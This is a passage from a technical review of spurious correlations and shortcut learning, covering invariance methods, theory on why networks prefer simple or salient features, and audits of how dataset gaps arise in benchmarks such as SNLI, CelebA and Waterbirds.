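EIIL assumes that the ordinary classifier relies on the spurious feature. This assumption holds when colour is spurious, because colour is the better predictor in the training images. When colour is the core feature, the same assumption causes EIIL to discard colour.

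Lin and colleagues instead use auxiliary information Z, such as the time or place of each observation. Their method, ZIN, searches for the way of dividing the rows by Z that makes the invariance penalty as large as possible, and trains a model to keep that penalty small. Z has to meet two conditions, which they state in terms of entropy, H, a measure of the uncertainty that remains about the label:

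- Once the core features are known, no division by Z gives further information about the label: H(Y given core features, division) = H(Y given core features).
- For every spurious feature, some division by Z changes what the feature reveals about the label: H(Y given feature) − H(Y given feature, division) is at least some fixed positive number.

The hospital column in the earlier example meets both conditions. Knowing the hospital reduces the uncertainty about the label from 0.722 to 0.675 bits when s is already known, but leaves it at 0.722 bits when c is already known. A division based on the label breaks the condition on core features. It could put the rows where c matches the label in one group and the rest in another, which would make c look unstable. EIIL can do this because it assigns each row to an environment separately.

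Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, the two conditions are sufficient for ZIN to select exactly the core features. They also prove that ZIN fails if either condition does not hold. These proofs cover selecting columns and linear combinations of them, but not the representations that neural networks learn. The conditions also refer to the core features, which are unknown, so choosing Z requires knowledge of how the data arose. In one experiment, models identified types of land cover in Africa from satellite data after training on other continents. Accuracy was 58.3% with ordinary training, 62.5% with ZIN using climate as Z, and 66.1% with ZIN using location as Z. Lin and colleagues say that accuracy was lower with climate than with location because climate itself carries information about land cover, which violates the condition on core features.

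### Diversity, sample size and computation

Environments that barely differ give little information even when someone has recorded them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure the difference with a diversity parameter γ. For each value x of the core features, they calculate the expected value of each spurious feature in each environment. Write Δ_j(x) for the difference between the highest and lowest of these values for spurious feature j. Then

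γ = √( average over x of the largest Δ_j(x)² ).

The statistical results assume a linear-Gaussian model. The label is a weighted sum of core features plus normally distributed noise, and each spurious feature is a multiple of the label plus noise. Only the multiples vary between environments. If they do not vary, γ is zero and every environment has the same distribution, so no amount of data can identify the core features.

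If the environments do differ, the number of rows needed from each one is proportional to

k(d − k) / (number of environments × γ²),

where k of the d dimensions are core. Well below this threshold, every method has a large error in the worst case, and well above it some method succeeds. Halving the diversity quadruples the number of rows needed. Doubling the number of environments at the same diversity halves the rows needed from each, but the total stays the same.

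The theorem also requires the environments to vary in every spurious direction, which takes more environments than spurious dimensions, as in the linear result of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Most of the simulations by Zhou and colleagues had four environments and 16 spurious features, so they illustrate the effect of diversity without meeting the theorem's conditions. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of selected features that were core from 20% to 100%. Selecting four of the 20 features at random would give 20%. Raising the number of rows from 200 to 2,000 increased this share from 70% to 100%.

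The paper's title refers to a computational barrier. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which a single combination of features determines the distribution of the label, and an additional spurious feature varies between environments. An exhaustive search can find the right combination from a moderate number of rows, but its running time grows exponentially. They show that any fast method would also solve a problem of finding hidden sparse patterns. They make the black-box assumption that a hard problem of this kind exists, without deriving its hardness from a better-known problem. They cite the difficulty of finding a planted clique (a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network) as motivation, but say that their assumption does not follow directly from it.

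In these problems, a simple comparison of covariances detects the spurious feature that varies. The hard part is finding which of the other features predict the label, as it is for noisy parities in a single environment, so having several environments does not remove that difficulty. The barrier does not apply to the linear-Gaussian model used for the sample threshold, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that typical datasets are this hard. In their simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

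They also varied diversity in coloured digits, using 2,000 training images. With γ = 0, worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where the model does worst) was 54% for ordinary training and 61% for IRM. With γ = 0.8, the figures were 76% and 84%. IRM's seven-point lead at γ = 0 cannot come from differences between environments, because there were none. On two sets of photographs, CelebA and Waterbirds, the "high diversity" setting removed the spurious association that the environments shared. The improvement on these photographs shows the benefit of less biased data and is little evidence about diversity in the theorem's sense.

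### Unrecorded variables that shift

The case for invariance depends on core features being stable, but an unrecorded variable can make them unstable. Suppose the label is x1 XOR x2, x1 is a coin flip, and nobody recorded x2. If x2 is 0 for 90% of patients at hospital A and 1 for 90% at hospital B, the label matches x1 in 90% of rows at A and 10% at B. A method that discards unstable features would discard x1, although the label depends on it. A separate rule for each hospital is right 90% of the time, while no single rule based on x1 does better than chance on the pooled rows.

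Suppose the table also contains x3, which matches x2 in 95% of rows at both hospitals. This makes x2 a hidden confounder, because it affects both a recorded feature and the label. The rule x1 XOR x3 is right 95% of the time at both hospitals and meets the formal condition for invariance, even though x3 is irrelevant to the target.

In *When Shift Happens* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues argue that such shifts are common in real tabular data. In one of their simulations, Y rises with X within each environment but falls with X in a regression on the pooled data. IRM and two related methods also got the direction wrong. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean, recovered the correct direction, and adding a feature related to the hidden confounder improved the predictions further.

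They also derive a general formula. Write Φ for the learned representation, Ŷ for the prediction, E for the environment, and I for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The formula is

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y given E) − I(Φ; Y given Ŷ).

The formula implies that a learner should make its representation as informative as possible about the label within each environment, even if the relationship between the two differs across environments. When features cause the label, which Reddy and colleagues consider the usual case in tables, the derivation assumes that the environment reveals at least as much about the label when the features are unknown as when they are known. This is false in the example with x1 and an unrecorded x2, where the hospital alone reveals nothing about the label but together with x1 predicts it correctly 90% of the time. Reddy and colleagues' own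 estimates for eight real datasets also violate the assumption. The formula therefore does not hold in general, although the example supports the narrower conclusion that good prediction can require relationships specific to an environment.

In one study, researchers used real tabular data to compare models given only the features judged to be causes of the outcome with models given every feature. For XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, using every feature raised average accuracy in new environments from 69.9% to 77.0%. Hidden confounding could explain the gain, but the researchers did not measure the confounders. For several datasets, they asked GPT-4o to suggest what the confounders might be.

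Instability is therefore good evidence that a feature is spurious only if the table records the other variables that affect the label and vary between environments. Without them, a core feature can also be unstable, as x1 is. Using a separate rule for each environment only partly solves this, because choosing a rule requires information about the environment where the classifier will be used. The rules for hospitals A and B give opposite answers for every patient, so at a third hospital someone would need labelled rows, or a feature such as x3, to choose between them.

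## Controlled training experiments: which features learners use

When rows are missing or rare, researchers can run experiments to see which function a particular learner ends up with, which proofs about the data cannot show. If they wrote the target function themselves, they know which features are irrelevant and can treat any dependence on those features as an error.

### A misleading feature at the root of a tree

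John and colleagues built a small dataset of this kind, called CorrAL, in 1994. The label is (A0 AND A1) OR (B0 AND B1). A fifth feature is a coin flip. A sixth, named "correlated", matches the label 75% of the time but has no effect on it, so it is a spurious feature.

A decision tree classifies a row by checking one feature at a time. ID3, C4.5 and CART, three widely used programs for growing trees, all put the correlated feature at the root, so the tree checks it first for every row. These programs choose each feature by how well it predicts the label by itself. If the four relevant features are independent coin flips, the best guess from A0 alone is right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the correlated feature. A0 does worse because it affects the label only in combination with A1, much like x1 and x2 in XOR.

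Splitting on the correlated feature divides the training rows into two groups, and the program must learn the rule separately in each group from fewer rows. In the tree John and colleagues print, ID3 found the correct rule in one group but used the coin flip in the other. C4.5 misclassified 18.8% of the test rows. John and colleagues then used backward elimination, which starts with all the features and repeatedly drops the one whose removal helps most. C4.5 made no errors with the features that remained. The training rows were the same both times, so the original error came from how C4.5 chooses features, not from a lack of information in the table.

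### Min-degree interpolators

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network on every row of the table outside one region and tested it on the rows inside. The network's answers there depend on its inductive bias.

They describe that bias with the Fourier-Walsh expansion, which writes a function as a weighted sum of products of features coded as +1 and −1. This is the same expansion that gives a feature's influence. The coefficient of each product is the average, over all rows, of the function times that product. The degree of a product is the number of features in it.

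The degree profile of a function lists the sum of squared coefficients at each degree, starting with the highest. One function has a lower profile than another if its sum is smaller at the highest degree where the two profiles differ. The min-degree interpolator is the function with the lowest profile among those that fit the training rows. It may take any real value on a missing row, and the sign of that value gives the predicted label.

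Abbe and colleagues illustrate this with three voters who each vote +1 or −1, where the target is the majority vote:

(x1 + x2 + x3 − x1·x2·x3) / 2.

Its degree profile is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0). Suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. Then (1 − x1)(1 − x2) is zero in every training row, so adding any multiple of it to the target leaves the fit unchanged. Adding x3/2 times this expression removes the product of three features and gives the min-degree interpolator:

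(x1 + x2 + 2·x3 − x1·x3 − x2·x3) / 2.

Its profile is (0, 1/2, 3/2, 0), which is lower than before because the first entry is zero, even though the squared coefficients have a larger sum. On the missing row where only voter 3 votes +1, this function equals +1, but the majority is −1. On the row where all three vote −1, it equals −3, which has the right sign.

### The four-row table again

In +1 and −1 coding, the target x1·x2 has degree profile (0, 1, 0, 0). The irrelevant feature x3 fits the labels of the four-row table equally well, and its profile of (0, 0, 1, 0) makes it the min-degree interpolator. A network biased toward min-degree interpolators therefore learns model B.

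With the row 001 restored, the rule of fewest features picks x1 XOR x2, but the min-degree interpolator is

(x1 + x2 + 2·x3 + x1·x2 − x1·x3 − x2·x3) / 3.

Its profile is (0, 1/3, 2/3, 0), so it has less weight on products of two features than XOR does. Its sign gives the labels of x3 AND (x1 OR x2), which are wrong on all three remaining missing rows. A bias towards low degree can therefore favour an irrelevant feature even when the table proves that both core features matter.

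One experiment by Abbe and colleagues has the same constraint as the four-row table. They used 15 features and kept only the rows where the product of three particular features was +1. The target was a weighted sum of the three pairwise products of those features. Each product could be replaced by the remaining feature, just as x3 can replace x1·x2. They trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and a random features model, which is a network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed. In both models, the coefficients on the pairwise products ended up near zero, and single features took their place.

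### What the theorems cover

Abbe and colleagues prove that, when the target depends on a fixed number of features, a random features model approaches the min-degree interpolator as first the number of hidden units and then the total number of features, d, grow without limit. The proof compares how strongly random hidden units respond to different products of features. On average, the squared coefficient on a product of k features is proportional to 1/d^k, so fitting a product of two features takes squared output weights roughly d times larger than fitting a single feature. If the output weights start at zero, gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, finds the solution with the smallest squared weights. That solution uses a lower-degree product when one fits the training rows equally well.

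The result depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum. If that function squares its input, single features have no advantage over products of two features. With the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, the bias toward single features is weaker but still present.

They also prove results for two kinds of linear network, which can represent only weighted sums of the features. If one feature is +1 in every training row, its effect cannot be distinguished from that of a constant. When training starts from small weights, these networks assign the effect to the constant and almost ignore the feature. This bias can therefore also make them nearly ignore a relevant feature, which becomes a problem if that feature changes after training.

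The evidence for Transformers is only experimental, and it is mixed. When Abbe and colleagues trained a Transformer on the product of four features, with one fixed at +1 and no other features in the table, it almost recovered the true target. When they added a few coin-flip features, it learned the min-degree solution instead. The running example has only three columns, which may therefore be too few to predict what a Transformer would do with it. A real table with many extra columns is closer to the theorem's setting.

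The order of the input features can also matter. In one experiment, the Transformer processed 16 features in sequence without explicit position information, and the target was the product of the first two. When the first feature was fixed at +1 during training, the coefficient on the product was 0.55. When the second was fixed instead, the coefficient was −0.02, so the network had learned only the first feature. Ordinary networks with several hidden layers showed a weaker bias and often kept part of the higher-degree solution.

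Low-degree solutions can fail even when every feature is relevant. Suppose the target is x1·x2·x3 and no training row has more than one −1. The min-degree interpolator, x1 + x2 + x3 − 2, fits all four training rows, but it gives −3 on a row with two −1s, where the correct value is +1. In a larger version with 15 features, Abbe and colleagues found that a network learned less of the full product and more low-degree terms as they lowered the number of −1s allowed in training.

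### Features with more than two values

The min-degree bias does not always appear when features can take more than two values. In Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen for non-Boolean Functions*, one target was x1·x2, with each feature equal to −1, 0 or 1. In every training row at least one of the two was 1, so the linear function x1 + x2 − 1 fitted perfectly. At a moderate learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), a Transformer instead settled close to a function of degree four:

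½ (x1 + x2 − x1² + x1·x2 − x2² + x1²·x2²).

The training data left out four of the nine combinations of x1 and x2:

| x1, x2 | Target | Linear interpolator | Function close to what the Transformer learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1, 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The higher-degree function is closer to the target on every missing combination but correct on only one. With a learning rate ten times lower, the coefficients were still changing after six million steps, but the network was not converging toward the linear function. In another experiment, where the target was constant and one feature never changed in training, the Transformer did learn the min-degree solution and ignored that feature.

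Pushkin and colleagues prove that random features models keep the bias if the values are coded as evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane, the simplest case being +1 and −1. With ordinary number codes the bias can disappear, so an analyst's choice of how to code the same information can affect what a network does on missing rows.

### When the informative rows are rare

A network can also follow x3 when every combination occurs, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model from the opening section. In that model, x3 matches the label in all but a share λ of rows. Each of the four common combinations has probability (1 − λ)/4, and each of the four rare ones has probability λ/4.

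Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Training adjusts both the weights from the features to the hidden units and the weights from the hidden units to the output, using a fresh batch of rows at every step. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases:

- In phase Ia, which is very short, each hidden unit's weight on x3 comes to have the same sign as its output weight. From then on, the unit pushes the prediction towards x3.
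- In phase Ib, the weights on x3 grow exponentially. The weights that represent XOR also grow by a roughly constant factor per step, but the constant push they receive at each step is smaller by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of features. By the end of the phase, the network's predictions follow x3 on almost every row.
- Phase II takes up most of training. The network is already confident and correct on the common rows, so they produce little further change in the weights. Growth in the weights on x3 slows, and the XOR weights hardly grow at all.

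Feature x3 gains its early lead because it is associated with the label by itself, while neither x1 nor x2 is. The correlated feature ended up at the root of the CorrAL tree for the same reason, although gradient descent and tree growing are very different procedures.

At the end of phase Ib, the rare rows are almost all wrong, and these errors push the weights on x3 back down. Whether they can stop the growth depends on how many rare rows there are. The average margin, γ, measures how confident the network is on the common rows. In phase II, the upward push from the common rows is roughly proportional to e^(−γ), and the downward push from the rare rows is roughly proportional to λ. The proof follows training until γ is about log log d, when e^(−γ) is about 1/log d, so λ must be much smaller than 1/log d for the weights on x3 to keep growing throughout. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof that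 accuracy on the rare rows tends to 0 therefore requires the share of rare rows to shrink as d grows.

In a simulation with 100 features, LaBonte and Muthukumar set λ to 0.1 and used batches of 5,000 rows, so each batch contained about 500 rows that contradicted y = x3. The weights on x3 still came to dominate, and the XOR weights stayed very small.

If we assume the target depends on at most two features, far fewer rows are enough to identify it. With 100 features, there are 79,200 ways to choose a pair and a function of that pair. Every wrong function disagrees with the target on at least 10% of the rows in this distribution. By the finite-class calculation used for random samples, 136 rows are enough to rule out all wrong functions with 95% confidence. A program that tried every pair would find XOR from a small part of the network's first batch.

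A learner can therefore fail to find the target function even when it is identifiable from the data. In the four-row table, only new rows or an outside assumption can help identify the target. In the XOR model with rare rows, the data and the assumption of two relevant features already determine the target, so a different learner would be enough. Low accuracy on rare rows does not by itself show whether the target is unidentifiable or the learner failed to find it.

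If λ stays fixed as d grows, the weights on x3 grow until the errors on rare rows balance the push from the common ones. In simulations with a large enough λ, the weights on x3 then shrank, and several hidden units learned XOR. The network ended up with some units for XOR and others for x3, and it could label both common and rare rows correctly while x3 still affected its score.

LaBonte and Muthukumar have no proof for the full network in this case, but they analyse a simplified version with a single hidden unit. It starts with the weight on x3 already at its balance point. The time until XOR overtakes x3 is then

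log( √γ* / w ) / ( 2λ(1 − λ)γ* ), where γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ)

and w is the starting size of the XOR weight. If w is 0.001, reducing the share of rare rows from 10% to 1% makes this time about 4.6 times longer, and reducing it to 0.1% makes it about 31 times longer. Someone who stops training early could therefore find a network that follows x3 even though more training would have produced XOR. These figures describe one idealised unit, so they are only a rough guide to how quickly a real network would change.

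The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer trained on two-valued features, only one of which is spurious, and assumes that no training row is reused. Datasets of photographs or patients meet few of these conditions. The result proves that this failure can happen with plentiful data, but it does not show how common the failure is.

### Simplicity

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why networks learn shortcuts, which lead to different predictions. The simplicity explanation is that networks favour features with a simple relationship to the label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that this preference can be extreme. A network may rely only on the simplest predictive feature and ignore more complex ones that also predict the label.

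The XOR theorem fits this explanation well. The feature x3 has an advantage because its relationship to the label is linear, while XOR needs a product of two features. Scale gives x3 no advantage, since x1, x2 and x3 all take the values +1 and −1. The network cannot reduce its error by memorising rows, because every batch is new. The min-degree interpolator gives an exact prediction for missing rows based on the same idea. However, experiments by Pushkin and colleagues show that degree is not always the right measure of simplicity.

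### Availability and predictivity

When two features are both linearly related to the label, simplicity alone cannot explain why a network prefers one. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They generated data from two numerical features, each with a sign that matched the label a chosen share of the time. They then spread the features over 100 input columns and multiplied each feature by its own scale. Because the features were correlated with each other, even the best possible classifier would use both to some extent. They therefore measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut feature than that classifier did.

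When both features matched the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. With a large enough difference in scale, they did so even when that feature matched the label less often than the other. Deeper networks had a stronger bias. Linear networks had little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function produced it. Availability also depends on how hard a feature is to extract, since passing one feature through a random nonlinear network shifted reliance to the other.

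Hermann and colleagues support the experiments with a calculation for very wide networks. Let a be a feature's scale and μ the distance of its average from zero within each class, in standard deviations. In a ReLU network, a less reliable feature with a larger scale has more effect than the other feature when its a·μ is higher. Features that match the label 85% and 90% of the time have μ values of 1.04 and 1.28, so the calculation predicts a bias towards the less reliable feature once its scale is more than about 1.24 times the other's. For linear networks, it predicts no bias at any scale.

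The calculation gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. It replaces the ReLU network with an approximation and assumes that the features vary little within each class. It also measures the bias by taking repeated derivatives with respect to each feature's scale, and the two features' derivatives first differ at the ninth. In the experiments on network depth, Hermann and colleagues used a scale ratio of 64.

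They found the same effect in images. Each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape was associated with the label. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller one predicted the label better. In a separate experiment, they used photographs of landbirds and waterbirds and controlled how often the background matched the type of bird. Networks relied on the background more than its reliability justified. Making the bird larger, covering parts of the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on photographs where bird and background disagreed. The target was the same throughout, so this is good evidence that how a feature appears in the input affects how much networks use it. It does not show that scale is the only difference between a bird and its background.

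### Margins

A third explanation applies even to linear classifiers whose core feature is always right. *Don't Blame Dataset Shift!* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes shortcuts to the tendency of ordinary training to produce large margins. A linear classifier's margin is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training row. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, continued training with the standard logistic loss (a measure of error that keeps falling as correct predictions become more confident) moves it towards the boundary with the largest margin.

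Suppose a table has 1,000 rows and a core feature c that always equals the label, coded as +1 or −1. A spurious feature s matches the label in 990 rows, but its values are +3 and −3. Each row also has a column of its own, which is 10 in that row and 0 in every other row, like a patient number coded with one column per patient. A classifier that uses only c labels every row correctly. The classifier with the largest margin has the score

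0.33·c + 0.22·s + (a small contribution from the row's own column).

The feature s can contribute as much as 0.65 to the score, so it outweighs c when the two disagree. In the ten training rows where they disagree, the row's own column corrects the score. A new patient has no such column, so the classifier is wrong whenever s and c disagree. The classifier's training margin is 1.73, compared with 1.05 for the best classifier that uses only c and the row columns.

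The simplicity explanation does not predict this failure, because c and s are equally simple. The margin explanation also predicts that the failure depends on the capacity to memorise exceptions. If we delete the 1,000 row columns, the largest-margin classifier uses only c, because a classifier that used s could no longer correct the ten exceptional rows. This is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks were nearly unbiased. Their data had 3,200 training rows and only 100 columns, so a linear network had little capacity to memorise individual rows.

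### Feature contamination

The other three explanations concern features associated with the label. In *Feature Contamination* (2024), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that networks can also pick up features with no such association. Suppose images with either label have an average brightness of 0.5. In a linear network, the early changes to the weight on brightness cancel out, because images with label 1 push it up as much as images with label 0 push it down. But if a ReLU unit has started to respond mainly to images with label 1, the other images barely change its weights. Nearly all the images that affect the unit push its weight on brightness in the same direction, so that weight grows along with the weights on the core features.

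The resulting network may label every image correctly at ordinary brightness. If brightness later rises far above the training range, the scores change and the network may start making errors. Collecting images in which brightness and the label are independent would not prevent these errors, because the two were already independent in the training data. This prediction distinguishes feature contamination from explanations based on spurious association.

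The mechanism works only when a feature's average within a class is not zero. The coin-flip features in the XOR model are coded as +1 and −1, so they average zero, and LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that their weights stay small compared with those on x3. Shifting an irrelevant column so that it averages zero may therefore affect how much weight a network gives it.

### Adding uninformative columns

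The simplest way to test for unwanted dependence on irrelevant features is to add columns unrelated to the label and measure how much accuracy falls. John and colleagues included such a test in 1994. The label was the XOR of five features, and five more features were random bits. Trained on 100 rows, ID3 misclassified half of the 1,024 possible rows, no better than guessing. After backward elimination, it made no errors. In data like these, each feature alone is associated with the label only by chance, so ID3 has no reliable basis for choosing its first split.

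In *Why Do Tree-Based Models Still Outperform Deep Learning on Tabular Data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) tested later learners on real tables, removing the least important columns from some and adding columns of random numbers to others. Removing columns narrowed the gap between simple neural networks and tree-based methods, and adding random ones widened it. When they rotated the data, which mixes the original columns together, the neural networks did better than the trees. This agrees with Ng's earlier proof that learners unaffected by rotation can need many more rows when most features are irrelevant. The networks were trained from scratch on each table, so the result may not apply to newer methods.

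Tabular foundation models are trained in advance on many tables and then make predictions for a new one without updating their weights. In *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) presented TabPFN, one such model trained on millions of synthetic tables. To test it, they shuffled the values of columns from real tables and added these columns as extra features. TabPFN's accuracy changed little, while that of an ordinary neural network fell substantially. Training on suitable tables can therefore greatly reduce a neural network's sensitivity to uninformative columns. *TabPFN-Wide* (2025) extended the approach to tables with more than 50,000 features by continuing the training on synthetic tables with many noisy columns.

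A model may use the added columns and still keep its accuracy, because their effects may cancel out. An investigator would have to apply the flip test to those columns to check. Shuffling also removes any association between a column and the label, apart from chance matches, so these tests measure tolerance of noise. They don't show what a foundation model would do with a column that matches every label, like x3 in the four-row table.

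## Audits of datasets: why combinations are missing or rare

In a controlled experiment, the researcher decides which rows to leave out, but someone who audits an existing dataset has to find the gaps and work out what caused them. Common causes are the large number of possible combinations, features that occur together in the world, people's choices about what to collect, annotators' habits, and filtering.

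### Where the gaps come from

Text has far more possible combinations than any dataset could hold. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains about 570,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) tested 28,000 different words from this corpus. If each word is a feature that is either present or absent, a complete table needs 2^28000 rows, a number with more than 8,400 digits. Most of those rows would be nonsense, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber the recorded ones. Gardner and colleagues point out that because so few pairs of recorded rows differ in a single word, a function whose label seldom changes when one feature flips can fit the data perfectly, even if the correct label changes often.

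Some combinations are rare because of how features occur together in the world. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for attributes such as hair colour. Sagawa and colleagues, who used it to study shortcuts, had these numbers of training photographs:

| CelebA | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |

Blond men make up less than 1% of the photographs. A classifier that labels every man "not blond" is right about 98% of the men, so using their hair could improve its accuracy on men only slightly. This unplanned gap partly reflects which celebrities are blond and may partly reflect whose photographs the collectors found, but the counts don't show how much each contributes.

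The people who collect the data can also create a gap by choosing what to include. Sagawa and colleagues did this deliberately in Waterbirds, where they pasted pictures of birds onto photographs of land or water:

| Waterbirds | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls a correlation world-induced if it exists before anyone collects data, and sampling-induced if the collection process creates it. Waterbirds has some of each, since real waterbirds tend to be near water, but the dataset's designers chose the 95% figure. The survey adds that people sometimes plant an association for other reasons,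 such as sabotaging a model (data poisoning) or marking who owns it (watermarking).

When annotators write the examples themselves, they can leave some combinations missing or rare. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and in MNLI, a later dataset for the same task, and an easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found that 32% of the contradictions in a sample from MNLI had a negation word, such as "not" or "never", in the hypothesis. The odds of the contradiction label were 2.86 times as high with a negation word as without one. The task doesn't require this association, since a negated sentence can also follow from a premise.

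Adversarial filtering deletes examples after collection. Curators train a model and remove the examples it finds easy, often because it can solve them through a simple association. Gardner and colleagues examined a filtered subset of SNLI that keeps examples on which a model's predictions varied during training. After balancing the labels, they compared it with a random sample of the same size, about 24% of the original data. The filtered subset had far fewer words associated with a label. But a word like "nobody" appears almost only in contradictions, so removing its association can mean deleting nearly every example that contains it. This leaves fewer misleading examples, but also few from which a model could learn what "nobody" does.

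### Competency problems

Gardner and colleagues define a competency problem as one in which no single feature carries information about the label. With two equally common labels,

p(y = 1 given x_i) = 0.5 for every feature i and each of its values.

They argue that language understanding should meet this condition. The word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. On this view, every association between a single word and a label is spurious, including those that reflect how people really write.

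Their model of annotator bias starts from an unbiased source where the condition holds. A person draws an example from it. If the example contains word i and has label 0, the person rejects it with probability r and draws again. Half of the examples with the word have label 1, and the person keeps all of those. The other half have label 0, and the person keeps a share 1 − r of them. Among the examples that remain,

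p(y = 1 given x_i = 1) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

This is 0.5 when r = 0 and rises to 1 as r approaches 1. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the model is a reasonable approximation of the result, not that annotators work this way.

To look for such bias, they compare the observed share p̂ of examples with a given label, among the n appearances of a word, with the share p0 expected without bias:

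z = (p̂ − p0) / √( p0(1 − p0)/n ).

Testing 28,000 words would produce many chance associations, so the 1% significance level is divided by 28,000. A word then needs a z of about 5 to be flagged. SNLI has three labels, so p0, the proportion expected by chance, is 1/3. A word that appears 100 times is flagged if at least about 57% of its appearances have the same label, while 36% is enough for a word that appears 10,000 times.

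Under the rejection model with two labels, the expected z is about √n × r/(2 − r). It grows without limit as n grows, however small r is:

| Rejection probability r | Share with label 1 | Appearances needed for an expected z of 4.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | about 220 |
| 10% | 52.6% | about 8,900 |
| 1% | 50.3% | about 970,000 |

Any bias therefore becomes detectable in a large enough dataset, but collecting more data from the same annotators does not reduce it. Gardner and colleagues suggest that using more annotators helps when their habits differ, because their biases partly cancel out. Adding annotators does not help with habits they all share, such as those they pick up from the same instructions.

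The test measures departure from the competency condition, not whether a feature is irrelevant. In the complete table for x1 XOR x2, every feature passes, including x1 and x2, which determine the label. In a complete table for x1 OR x2, the label is 1 whenever x1 or x2 is 1, so with enough copies of the rows the test would flag both features, even though the target depends on them. Gardner and colleagues found something similar in a grammar dataset where the task was to decide whether a phrase belongs to a verb or a noun. The combination of "have" and "of" almost determines the answer, but they do not count it as an artifact. Treating a task as a competency problem is an assumption about the target that the test cannot check.

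Gardner and colleagues also looked for signs that models had learned these associations. They gave trained classifiers single-word inputs and compared the 50 words with the highest z for a label with the 50 lowest. A model trained on SNLI gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. For a model trained on RTE, a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. They caution that a one-word input is unnatural and may not show how the model treats the same word in a full sentence.

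### Balancing too little and too much

One way to fill gaps that create misleading associations is to make small edits to existing examples and label the results again. Suppose 80% of the examples with some word have label 1, and the editor keeps the word but changes other parts of the text. If every edit reverses the label, only 20% of the edited examples have label 1, so the association among them is just as strong in the other direction. If half of the edits reverse the label, the share is 50% and the association disappears.

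Gardner and colleagues prove a more general version of this, assuming that the bias, the choice of features to edit and the changes of label are independent. They admit that this assumption is unrealistic for human editors, but two edited datasets still showed the pattern. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, edits reversed the label 43% of the time for the median word, and almost no word in the edited questions had a detectable association. In a set of IMDB film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many associations as the originals.

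Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that removing single-word associations is not enough. They give a tiny training set for judging sentiment:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so the set is balanced for single words. A model can still memorise the four two-word phrases instead of learning what the words mean. It would then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good", and would have to guess on "good" by itself. This table is XOR, with one feature for "good" or "bad" and another for "very" or "not". To remove the misleading phrases, a curator would also have to balance pairs of words, and the same argument then applies to longer phrases.

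But balancing pairs can remove the signal, because in the complete table for x1 XOR x2 all the information about the label is in the pair. Schwartz and Stanovsky show that balancing the pairs would mean adding each of the four rows again with the opposite label, which would leave no information about the label in the table. In a text dataset, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest document has the same effect. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing could remove every spurious association and keep enough signal to learn from.

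For XOR of two features, the right level of balancing is single features. This removes x3's association and leaves the XOR intact, as does restoring the four missing rows of the four-row table. For a target that depends on x1 alone, even balancing single features removes the signal. The right level therefore depends on the target, which cannot be identified from the data. The extreme case also requires false labels, since no careful annotator would label the row 00 as 1 when the target gives 0. In a noise-free table, adding correctly labelled rows can only bring the table closer to completeness. The argument has more force against filtering, which can delete informative rows without any mislabelling.

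Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race between curators and models. Curators filtered several benchmarks to remove easy associations, and larger models soon scored well on them anyway:

| Benchmark | Early baseline | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 59% | 86% |
| HellaSWAG | 47% | 93% |
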